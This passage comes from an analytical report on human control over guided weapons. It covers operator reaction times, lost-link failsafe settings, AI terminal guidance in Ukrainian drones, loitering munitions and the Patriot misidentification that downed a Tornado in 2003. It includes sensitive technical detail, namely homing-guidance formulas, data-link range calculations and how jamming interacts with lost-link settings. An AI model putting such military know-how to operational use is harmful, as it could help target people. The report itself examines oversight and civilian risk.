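People grasped the layout fairly quickly. Their judgements of the number of cars did not improve significantly between 7 and 20 seconds of viewing, and their judgements of the cars' positions did not improve significantly between 12 and 20 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving significantly between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can track how they move. Eye-tracking data from 21 participants fit this explanation, since people looked at the mirrors less often as a clip went on.

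Participants who felt they had had too little time did not reliably do worse at placing the cars. An operator may therefore feel ready to decide without having understood the scene, although a study of this size could easily miss a weak connection between participants' impressions and their performance.

Other driving research gives similar figures. In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout. Lu and colleagues also cite simulator research suggesting that drivers may take 20 or even 40 seconds to control the car steadily again.

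These figures don't transfer easily to weapons. The traffic in the clips was simple, with no braking or lane changes, and the participants came from an engineering university, where people tend to have above-average spatial skills. They were rested, undistracted and knew what the task would be. For such reasons, Lu and colleagues say their results may be underestimates. They also reject any single recommended warning time, because the time people need depends heavily on how complex the traffic is.

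The task also left out most of what a recall involves. Participants had to say where the cars were, not which driver was dangerous or what to do about it. A targeting officer has to judge whether the people around a lorry are soldiers or farmers, perhaps from a grainy infrared picture, and may have to ask a lawyer or a superior. But an operator who has watched the lorry for an hour already knows something about the scene, while the participants started from nothing with every clip. About 7 to 20 seconds is a plausible minimum for taking in an unfamiliar moving scene, but not for deciding whether to call off an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites the study to support a five-second legal minimum for human decisions, but leaves out the finding about speed.

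### When the operator is busy

Cummings ran a simulation in which 42 Navy personnel monitored Tomahawk missiles in flight and retargeted them when the situation changed. They also received questions in a chat window on the same display, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. She had told them repeatedly that retargeting was their highest priority and chat their lowest.

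Many participants answered all the chat messages first, even when a retargeting problem was urgent. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the alert. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, which combined the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was modest, at about −0.29, and she called the analysis exploratory because it had not been part of the original design. Even so, the finding is a reason not to count notice time from the moment an alert appears, because the operator may not turn to it at once.

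The problem grows with the number of weapons. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review an experiment in which one person could handle up to twelve Tomahawks, because the missiles flew and navigated themselves. But suppose three missiles on the six-minute flight need a decision at the same moment and the operator takes 45 seconds over each. The third missile waits an extra 90 seconds. News about that missile would come too late to act on if it arrived during the last 69% of the flight, compared with the last 45% if the operator had only one missile to deal with.

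Designers can reduce the workload by asking people to do less. Cummings and colleagues distinguish "management by consent", which puts a person in the loop, from "management by exception", which puts a person on the loop with limited time for a veto. A veto before launch is a refusal with a deadline, so the same inequality applies. The two schemes differ most when the person misses the deadline, because the weapon then fires under management by exception but not under management by consent.

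Experiments don't all favour one scheme. In studies by Ruff and colleagues, operators controlling up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best when the system needed their consent to act. With more drones, constant requests for approval can overwhelm people, and management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, has improved performance in some scheduling tasks. Cummings and colleagues still consider management by exception dangerous in military command because of automation bias. They cite Patriot crews in Iraq, who had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement.

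Requiring an operator's consent has a milder form of the same weakness. In another of the experiments, operators got used to approving armed drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that were not targets. More time would have helped only if they had used it to check the proposals. Van Diggelen and colleagues also consider short deadlines unfair, because a person who is given a decision without enough time or information to make it becomes a scapegoat for the system's design.

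### What a weapon does when its link fails

Links fail for ordinary reasons such as terrain, and because enemies jam them. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what a system should do when it loses contact with its operator. The choices are easiest to see in civilian software such as PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the actions that users can choose for a lost data link: hold, return, land, disarm or terminate the flight. Users can also disable the response. A separate setting determines how long the link must be down before the drone reacts.

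The table applies the four main choices to an armed system. It shows what designers could do, not what particular weapons do.

| Setting | What the weapon would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carry out the attack as last approved | Nobody can act on later news |
| Hold | Circle and wait for the link to return | It may run out of fuel or be an easy target |
| Return | Fly back to a chosen point | It may be unable to land, and it carries a live warhead towards friendly forces |
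| Disarm | Make the warhead safe | The attack fails even if it was justified, and the weapon still comes down somewhere |

The word "disarm" can be misleading, because on a PX4 drone it means stopping the motors. A munition that only stopped its motors would fall with its warhead still live.

Even civilian drones are sometimes set to continue a mission after the pilot loses radio control. According to one version of its documentation, the PX4 autopilot ignores this loss by default during a pre-programmed mission. This is sensible for a drone photographing a field, since the route is already loaded and stopping halfway may be no safer than finishing. With the same setting, an armed drone on a pre-programmed attack would finish the attack.

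According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most of the autopilot's failsafes begin with a hold that lasts a set number of seconds, so that the user can notice what is happening and override the response. A fast missile has less time for such a pause, because it would travel 2.65 kilometres if it waited 10 seconds without a signal before treating the link as lost.

A simple rule such as "disarm when the link fails" would not work for the missile on the six-minute flight, because its crew expects to lose the link 20 kilometres from the target and every missile would disarm itself there. The crew could instead set it to divert to a safe point if the link fails before 302 seconds and to continue if it fails later. After an early failure, this would prevent the missile from flying on for several minutes when no one could call it back, but it would not help if a bus arrives in the last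 170 seconds.

The choice of setting also affects what an enemy gains from jamming. If the missile continues without its link, jamming prevents the operator from calling it back but doesn't protect the target. If the missile diverts, an enemy who can jam the link early enough can defeat the attack. A commander who expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong military reason to choose "continue", even though operators are most likely to lose the ability to intervene under heavy jamming.

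## Missiles and drones that finish an attack without a data link

Many guided weapons normally lose contact with their operators during an attack, so engineers give them a sensor, called a seeker, and enough software to complete the last part of the attack alone. Some only have to keep tracking a target that a person has already shown them. Others have to find the target again among whatever else is nearby, which leaves more room for mistakes.

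### From launch to impact

*Integrated Guidance and Control for Homing Missiles* (Palumbo, Reardon and Blauwkamp, 2004) divides a typical guided flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases. The paper is about interceptors, which destroy other missiles, but these phases fit most homing weapons. Some missiles skip the boost or midcourse phase, but every precision-guided missile has a terminal phase.

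An attack on a ship might go like this:

1. The crew loads the ship's position, course and speed, and perhaps a description of how it looks on radar or in infrared, then launches the missile.
2. A rocket motor brings the missile up to speed.
3. In midcourse flight, the missile steers by its own navigation system towards the place where the ship should be. If it has a data link, someone can send it a newer position.
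4. Near that place, the seeker switches on and searches.
5. Software compares what the seeker detects with the description and settles on an object.
6. The missile homes in on that object until it hits.

By the fourth step, people have chosen the warhead, the target or its description, and where the search begins, but not the specific object the software will select.

The homing itself is fairly simple. Palumbo and colleagues call proportional navigation one of the oldest and most frequently used steering rules. The missile turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating:

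sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5, and the rotation rate is in radians per second. If the target stays at the same bearing while it gets closer, the rotation rate is zero and the missile is already on a collision course. If the line of sight rotates by 1 degree per second at a closing speed of 300 metres per second, a missile with N = 4 accelerates sideways at about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice the acceleration of gravity. The formula does not depend on what the object is, so a missile steers as accurately towards a ferry as towards a frigate.

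For interceptors, the terminal phase begins a few seconds to tens of seconds before impact. Total flight times vary much more. The British guide *Navigation in Weapon Systems* gives 30 seconds or less of powered flight for some close-in weapons and a couple of hours for long-range ones. The link can fail well before the terminal phase starts, so the period when nobody can recall the weapon may be much longer than the terminal phase.

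### Why the link ends

The radio signals that most data links use travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. Over smooth ground or sea, the greatest distance is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Geometry alone would give 3.57 instead of 4.12, but the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is.

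Suppose a ship has an antenna 30 metres above the sea and its missile flies at 20 metres. The link reaches 4.12 × (√30 + √20), or about 41 kilometres. If the missile descends to 5 metres to hide from radar, the range falls to about 32 kilometres. An aircraft at 10,000 metres could stay in contact with a missile at 20 metres out to about 430 kilometres, so a force with a spare aircraft or a satellite can use it as a relay.

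A radio link is harder to maintain over land. A pilot with an antenna on a 5-metre mast could reach a drone flying at 60 metres from about 41 kilometres away over perfectly flat ground. But a drone diving at a target 20 kilometres away would drop below the radio horizon at a height of about 7 metres, and a hill or a row of trees would block the signal earlier.

Jamming drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes how Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones to disrupt signals over much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told Bondar that Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

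The two methods affect recall very differently. Small attack quadcopters fly at up to 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second), according to *Ukranian Drones*, an online copy of The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). At that speed, a drone crosses a 300-metre zone in about ten seconds, whereas a long-range jammer could cut off the pilot for several minutes.

Crews can also choose to give up the ability to recall a weapon by not transmitting to it, because an enemy who detects the signal may find the weapon or the people controlling it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it wants its drones to fly out, drop a bomb and return in complete radio silence.

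Some armies keep the data link by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot can call off the attack until the last moment unless the cable breaks. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press, expected these drones to become more common and described the AI targeting that his unit had tested as "still raw, unfinished tech".

### Finding the target again

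With *lock-on before launch*, the seeker is already tracking the target when the crew fires, so the crew can first check that it has found the right object. The missile then has to keep following that object. With *lock-on after launch*, the crew fires before the seeker can detect the target, usually because the target is too far away. The missile then has to find the target without the crew's help.

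As with the tanks that scatter, delay enlarges the area that the weapon has to search. *Navigation in Weapon Systems* lists long-range missiles with a speed of 265 metres per second and a range of at least 250 kilometres. A 250-kilometre flight takes nearly 16 minutes, and a ship moving at 30 knots covers about 14.6 kilometres in that time. If the ship's course after launch is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 670 square kilometres. A position update two minutes before the seeker switches on would shrink the circle to about 11 square kilometres. The update makes the weapon more likely to hit the right ship, even if the link carries no command to abort.

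The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, is a familiar example of lock-on after launch. Providence, an American magazine about Christianity and foreign policy, describes an attack step by step. The pilot picks up an aircraft on the fighter's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the best course to intercept it.

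Providence, like Horowitz, objects to the phrase "in the loop" because its meaning depends on whether the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire. That objection is right, but it overlooks the moment when the missile's radar finds the aircraft again. This moment hardly matters if there is no other aircraft to find. The flight is also short, lasting about 30 seconds over 40 kilometres at 1,320 metres per second, the guide's speed for air-to-air missiles. But the pilot checked only one aircraft, and a friendly fighter could enter the same airspace during the flight.

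The LRASM is a long-range anti-ship missile developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and made by Lockheed Martin. Wood and colleagues say it can select specific targets among groups of surface vessels, which they count as last-mile autonomy.

A crew might use this kind of missile in two different ways. The crew might choose one destroyer, which the missile then has to recognise among its escorts and may fail to find. Or the crew might supply a description that fits several ships and let the missile select one, in which case no person has chosen which ship to attack.

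The matching rule also affects what happens when the target isn't there. Suppose the software scores each ship from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the destroyer, and the destroyer has left. A tanker scores 0.55 and a ferry 0.40. A missile that attacks the best match hits the tanker, but one that requires a score of at least 0.80 attacks neither. However, heavy rain might lower the real destroyer's score to 0.75, and the second missile would then ignore it. These scores are invented, but any designer of such a missile has to make this trade-off, and nobody can correct the missile's choice during an attack if the link has gone.

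### How a Ukrainian drone keeps its lock

Most of the recent evidence about terminal guidance comes from Ukraine, where jamming made cheap piloted drones unreliable. Companies responded with small add-on modules with a camera, a computer and software. One of these companies, The Fourth Law, told CSIS its module costs about $50 to $100.

CSIS describes how a pilot operates VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone by live video, with a display that shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the drone has to cross a jammed zone, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it is through. The drone has no target at this stage. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and turns on the lock. The drone dives at the selected point, and if the link still works, the pilot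 can make small corrections.

For each video frame, the software mainly has to find where the selected patch of the previous frame has moved. In The Fourth Law's system, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. None of this requires a signal from the pilot, so a jammer near the target comes too late to stop the attack.

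When a pilot locks a drone onto an object after takeoff, this is technically lock-on after launch. But the pilot sees the object on a screen at the moment of the lock, as a crew does with lock-on before launch. Recall depends more on whether a person has seen what the weapon locked on to before the link ends than on whether the weapon has left the ground.

The New York Times describes an attack on warehouses in Borysivka, near the Russian border, where Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Jammers had stopped another pilot's two attempts with ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a second crew used a Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and navigator compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on a building and locked the drone on to it. The drone lost its signal on the way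 down but continued and exploded against an outer wall. The reporter couldn't establish whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

A lock does not in itself end human control. In a test in western Ukraine described in the same article, a pilot from the company NORDA Dynamics locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car and took his hands off the controls. Just before impact he took over again and steered the drone away, then repeated the exercise. His link worked throughout. The reporter points out that good light, low speeds, a clear view and the presence of only one car also made the test easy.

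NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target. By summer 2025 the distance had grown to 2,000 metres, which at 31 metres per second lengthens the final run from about 13 seconds to 64. The longer distance helps a pilot lock on before the drone reaches a jammed area. If a jammer covered only the 300 metres around the target, the pilot could still call off the attack for about 54 seconds after locking on, and would lose contact for the last 10. The pilot might have no chance to intervene during the final run if the whole area were jammed.

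### The claimed hit rates

Supporters of terminal guidance often quote hit rates of 70 to 80%, compared with 10 to 20% for piloted drones. The CSIS report is one source of these numbers, and Bondar says several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. A Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 gives similar figures from a Ukrainian official, but these were predictions of what AI guidance could achieve. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, attributes the Bumblebee's hit rate to a sales pamphlet.

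| Source | Piloted drones | Drones with AI terminal guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| CSIS, front-line operators | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given | Operators' own accounts |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate and prediction |
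| DroneXL | Not given | Over 70% for the Bumblebee | The manufacturer's pamphlet |

None of these figures comes from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with both kinds of drone. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. An increase to 80% is eightfold from 10%, but only 1.6-fold from a skilled pilot's 50%. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade told The New York Times, as did other technicians, that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

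The figures may also count different things. If a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on and 45 hit, the hit rate is 75% of locks but 45% of launches. Crews also save Bumblebees for important missions, according to *Ukranian Drones*, and the brigades that received them were among Ukraine's best managed. Their crews would probably have done better than average with ordinary drones too.

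Terminal guidance very likely helps inexperienced pilots under jamming, since it can keep a drone flying that would otherwise crash, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A hit means only that the drone reached the selected object, or came within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius" of it, not that the pilot selected the right object.

### From a few thousand to routine use

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she estimated the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

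Production then grew quickly. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units. In September 2025, a large Ukrainian drone maker and The Fourth Law announced mass production of drones with built-in terminal guidance. The Fourth Law's founder told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that most front-line drones would probably have similar systems within six to nine months. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, reports that AI guidance spread to short-range quadcopters in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

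The Hornet, made by the same company as the Bumblebee, is one of these fixed-wing drones and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Both claims rest on one unnamed defence source. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, but that operators still actively control some of those sent against valuable targets.

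A human pilot can sometimes steer the final approach even at long range. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries. Its operator receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages and usually steers the last part by hand, even against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Officials declined to explain how the link works at that distance.

### Spiderweb, Switchblade and Cheongeom

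On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, using dozens of small drones that agents had reportedly smuggled into Russia on trucks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* says the attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, including some of Russia's most advanced bombers.

According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with computer vision. Ukraine says the drones did use AI when they lost contact, but that doesn't establish how many of the hits happened without a pilot. It is also unclear how much of the target selection the software did. If an operator had marked one bomber, the drone only had to keep its lock, but with a row of bombers marked, it might have selected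 which one to hit.

Conditions were unusually favourable for letting the drones finish the attack on their own. Parked bombers are large and stationary. Air bases have fewer civilians around than most places, and a drone that hit the wrong bomber would still have hit a military target.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, is a clearer example of a weapon that carries out a choice a person has already made. Early versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but operators still flew them for most of the attack and had to give up control only in the final dive.

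South Korea's Cheongeom missile, made by Hanwha Aerospace, may be able to select a target without its operator. According to the description quoted by Wood and colleagues, it can "automatically capture fixed targets in case of emergency without operator intervention". If "capture" means keeping a lock that the operator has made, the missile resembles the Switchblade. If it means finding a new target, the software selects the target just when the operator can't check it. The restriction to fixed targets helps in either case, because a stationary vehicle is easier to follow and can't drive into a village. It matters a great deal whether "emergency" means a lost link or something broader, but the description does not define the term.

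Wood and colleagues describe autonomy that takes over when a link fails as a fail-safe because the mission can still succeed. This amounts to setting the weapon to "continue" if it loses its link, which protects the mission rather than civilians near the target.

### Is release the decision?

Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but armies don't usually say that gunners have lost control of it, because its flight carries out an officer's decision to fire. On this view, a missile that homes in on its target without a data link is a more accurate shell, and the human decision is whether to release it.

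There is a good case for letting drones finish an attack without a data link. A piloted drone without terminal guidance can crash anywhere when it loses its link, with its explosives still on board. CSIS reports that crews with AI guidance often need one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine, so fewer drones end up somewhere unintended. Wood and colleagues think the problems of last-mile autonomy are mostly reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes, which armies also have to assess for other weapons.

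The shell comparison fits the warehouse in Borysivka well, because two people had checked the building, it couldn't move and the drone reached it soon after the lock. It fits less well when the scene changes after release. Artillery has this problem too, since a family might walk up to a gun position while a shell is in the air. But a shell lands near coordinates that somebody has checked, whereas a homing weapon follows its target. Suppose a drone flying at 31 metres per second locks on to a lorry 1 kilometre ahead, driving away at 40 kilometres per hour. The drone needs about 50 seconds to catch up, and by then the lorry has gone another 550 metres, perhaps into a market square. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away if there was still time to notice and decide, as in the six-minute missile flight. Without the link, the explosion happens wherever the drone catches the lorry,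 even though nobody looked at that place when deciding to attack.

The seeker may also lock onto the wrong object. Artillery errors are mostly errors of distance, and gunners can estimate how far shells will scatter around the aim point, but a seeker can precisely hit something that nobody chose. If a bus passes in front of a lorry, the tracking software may lose the lorry and follow the bus. Bohdan complained that the AI system his unit tried didn't handle moving targets well, such as a vehicle on uneven ground.

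Software that helps a pilot aim can cause the same error. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), Mex, a Ukrainian pilot, told Reuters that his guidance system has been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he sets the aim point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software will adjust to the car. This helps if he meant to hit that car and aimed slightly to one side, but if he meant to hit a trench beside it, the adjustment moves the attack from soldiers to whoever is in the car.

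Better recognition would reduce such errors but not remove them. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can identify infantry, tanks, lorries, minivans and civilian cars, according to CSIS. But correctly identifying a minivan doesn't establish whether soldiers or children are inside. A pilot may know because a surveillance drone has followed that minivan from a barracks, but this knowledge is useless if the seeker switches to another vehicle.

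Crews can reduce both risks by releasing the weapon closer to the target, giving it a smaller area to search or requiring a closer match. Whether such limits can replace recall is a larger question. Crews can also wait to approve the attack until they have seen what the weapon has locked onto. A Bumblebee crew can do this because the drone sends back video until the link fails. A crew that fires an LRASM at a ship beyond the horizon usually has to release it before the seeker has found a target, so the officer can approve an attack on a particular destroyer but cannot check that the missile has locked onto the same ship.

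## Loitering munitions and air defence systems that choose among targets

Crews usually launch a homing missile at a particular target, but they may launch a loitering munition with only a description of a target. It can then circle for hours until something matches the description. Air defence systems also choose among the objects they detect, often with a minute or less to do so. People have more ways to intervene with these weapons than with a missile that has no data link, but air defence crews have still shot down friendly aircraft.

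### How a loitering munition searches

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 types of loitering munition from public sources. If a munition can search by itself, the crew marks an area on a map, and the munition flies there by satellite navigation or along a stored route. Software then compares data from the camera, heat sensor or radio receiver with a target profile, which is a stored description of a target such as a tank or a radar. The search can last until the fuel or battery runs low, unless the crew sets a time limit.

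Suppose a munition flies at 30 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. It examines 21.6 square kilometres an hour, so a box of 12 square kilometres takes about 33 minutes. With three hours of fuel, it could cover the same box five times. On the later passes it would also examine lorries that drove in after the crew launched it, so a small box limits the munition much less if it stays there for the full three hours.

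Of the 24 types, 14 have target profiles for attacking people, and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Depending on the type, those 14 can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, a hundred times the area of one with a 5-kilometre radius. Crews can confine the search to a small part of that area, but the hardware doesn't require this.

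What happens after a match depends on the weapon. The Harop, an Israeli munition with a camera and a two-way data link, lets its operator intervene at several points. The operator chooses the area, can redirect the munition while it flies or circles, and inspects the target on video before authorising an attack. After that, the operator can still order a *wave-off*, which makes the munition break off its dive. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, says the same Harop can then attack again. This gives the operator less reason to continue a doubtful attack, because calling it off doesn't waste the weapon.

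A wave-off, like any other recall, has a deadline. A munition that starts its dive 1 kilometre from the target at 50 metres per second hits after 20 seconds. If it needs 3 seconds to pull up, the operator has 17 seconds to see a problem, decide and send the command. Judging by the driving studies, that may be too little time for someone who has just switched from another screen.

### Harpy, Kargu-2, V2U and Altius

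The Harpy is the best-documented loitering munition that can choose a target and attack it without approval. Israel developed it in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars, and China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought variants. Before launch, the crew loads a search area and the frequency bands of the radars it wants to hit. When the munition's receiver picks up a matching signal, the Harpy can home in on the source without direct supervision. The manufacturer lists an endurance of nine hours and a communication range of 200 kilometres.

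A radar signal is more distinctive than a camera image, since a tractor can look like a tank but doesn't transmit like a radar. But the signal's frequency gives no information about what is next to the radar. Horowitz's worry about a radar on a hospital roof therefore applies to the Harpy too, and the munition may detect that radar hours after anyone last checked the area.

If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can abort its attack and return to circling. The radar's crew, rather than the attacker, triggers this apparent recall. That suits the attacker fairly well, because a radar that is switched off can't help anyone shoot at aircraft. But it doesn't help patients in a hospital next door, because they can't switch the radar off.

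Much less is clear about how armed forces have used the Harpy. Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when crews operate it autonomously. In the early 2000s, the manufacturer also developed a data link to let an operator designate targets remotely. Two Harpies that look the same from the ground may therefore allow very different amounts of human control.

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, against militias a year earlier. The panel appeared to describe it as a lethal autonomous weapon that attacked without human supervision. STM denied this and said that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. But Bode and Watts point out that before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", along with image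 processing and deep learning.

The advertising makes it plausible that a Kargu-2 could attack without approval, but it doesn't establish that anyone in Libya used that mode, or that software rather than a pilot chose the targets. Flight logs or the crews' orders would be far better evidence than either of STM's statements, since a company has reasons to stress autonomy to buyers and human control to critics.

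In 2023, Bode and Watts wrote that armed forces did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, because most manufacturers say an operator must authorise each attack. Russia's V2U would be an exception if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it selects its own targets and that nobody can stop it after launch, but this is one side's account of an enemy weapon. If engineers find no radio in a crashed drone, they have good grounds for saying that nobody could have recalled it. A powerful onboard computer is weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because the computer could also help it navigate or follow a vehicle that someone had picked in advance.

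Anduril has given conflicting descriptions of its Altius, one with a human on the loop and the other with a human in the loop. Both could be accurate if customers can change the setting, but neither is a record of what a crew did in combat.

### One drone with three settings

A single weapon design can have settings that make it wait for an operator's approval, give the operator time to veto an attack, or let it attack without either check. The table shows what a hypothetical drone would do in each setting after its software matches a lorry to the target profile. The veto setting gives the operator 15 seconds to object.

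| Setting | The operator is looking at another screen | The data link fails just after the match |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each attack | It keeps circling | It doesn't attack |
| Veto within 15 seconds | It attacks after 15 seconds | It attacks after 15 seconds, unless its lost-link setting prevents this |
| Neither | It attacks at once | It attacks at once |

The drone could have the same wings, camera and warhead in all three rows. But approving or vetoing an attack requires a data link, so a drone without a radio can only attack autonomously or not at all.

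Orders can also weaken human control. A commander under pressure might tell operators to approve every match, which would leave the approval setting in place but remove most of its value. An order to keep radio silence would prevent operators from using their veto.

Changing the setting may not take much engineering. Bode and Watts report that the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If so, the manufacturer and its customers require an operator's approval largely by choice, and they could reverse that choice.

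### What air defence crews settle in advance

Air defence crews seldom have time to consider each target from scratch, so they make many of their decisions beforehand. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis (the US Navy's system for controlling a warship's air defences) can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Much of the human control therefore lies in setting those conditions, including which tracks, or radar records of an object's movement, count as threats.

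| System | What people settle beforehand | What they can still do during an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to switch to automatic mode | Take back control, which stops the next burst but not shells already in the air |
| Aegis | How the ship identifies tracks, and which ones it may engage automatically | Order the crew to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement |
| Patriot | The criteria for a hostile track, the identification codes, the operating mode and whether launchers are ready | Approve or halt a launch, depending on the mode, or abort a missile in flight |

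Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that investigators can trace failures in these older, rule-following systems afterwards, but can't do so in machine-learned ones. Tracing a failure later doesn't necessarily help a crew that has a minute to decide and doesn't know which rule produced the symbol on its screen.

The Patriot has the most thoroughly documented failures. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

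Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers a high level of automation reasonable there. The Patriot works lower, in more cluttered airspace where tracks are much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode is also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

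When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the system after the war and increasingly trusted the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but writes that his warning had no effect.

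### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait behind another Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path as it began to descend met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery.

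The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and launched a missile. It killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Several things that people had settled in advance, or thought they had, turned out to be wrong:

- The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
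- The Tornado's IFF system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew didn't know that the aircraft wasn't answering.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only through another battery's radio, and the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

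Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. A minute was also too short for much checking, especially as the crew had to relay any questions through a neighbouring battery.

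US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its rules, and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This fits the British findings, which included the rules of engagement among the causes.

It is not entirely clear how much of the decision the crew made. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests human approval, but Hawley attributes both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Approval was a weak safeguard in either case, because almost everything the crew knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it.

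### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks that commanders wanted a "second look" before an engagement. The new arrangement meant that a launch depended on two settings:

| Operating mode | Launchers | When the computer classifies a track as hostile |
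|---|---|---|
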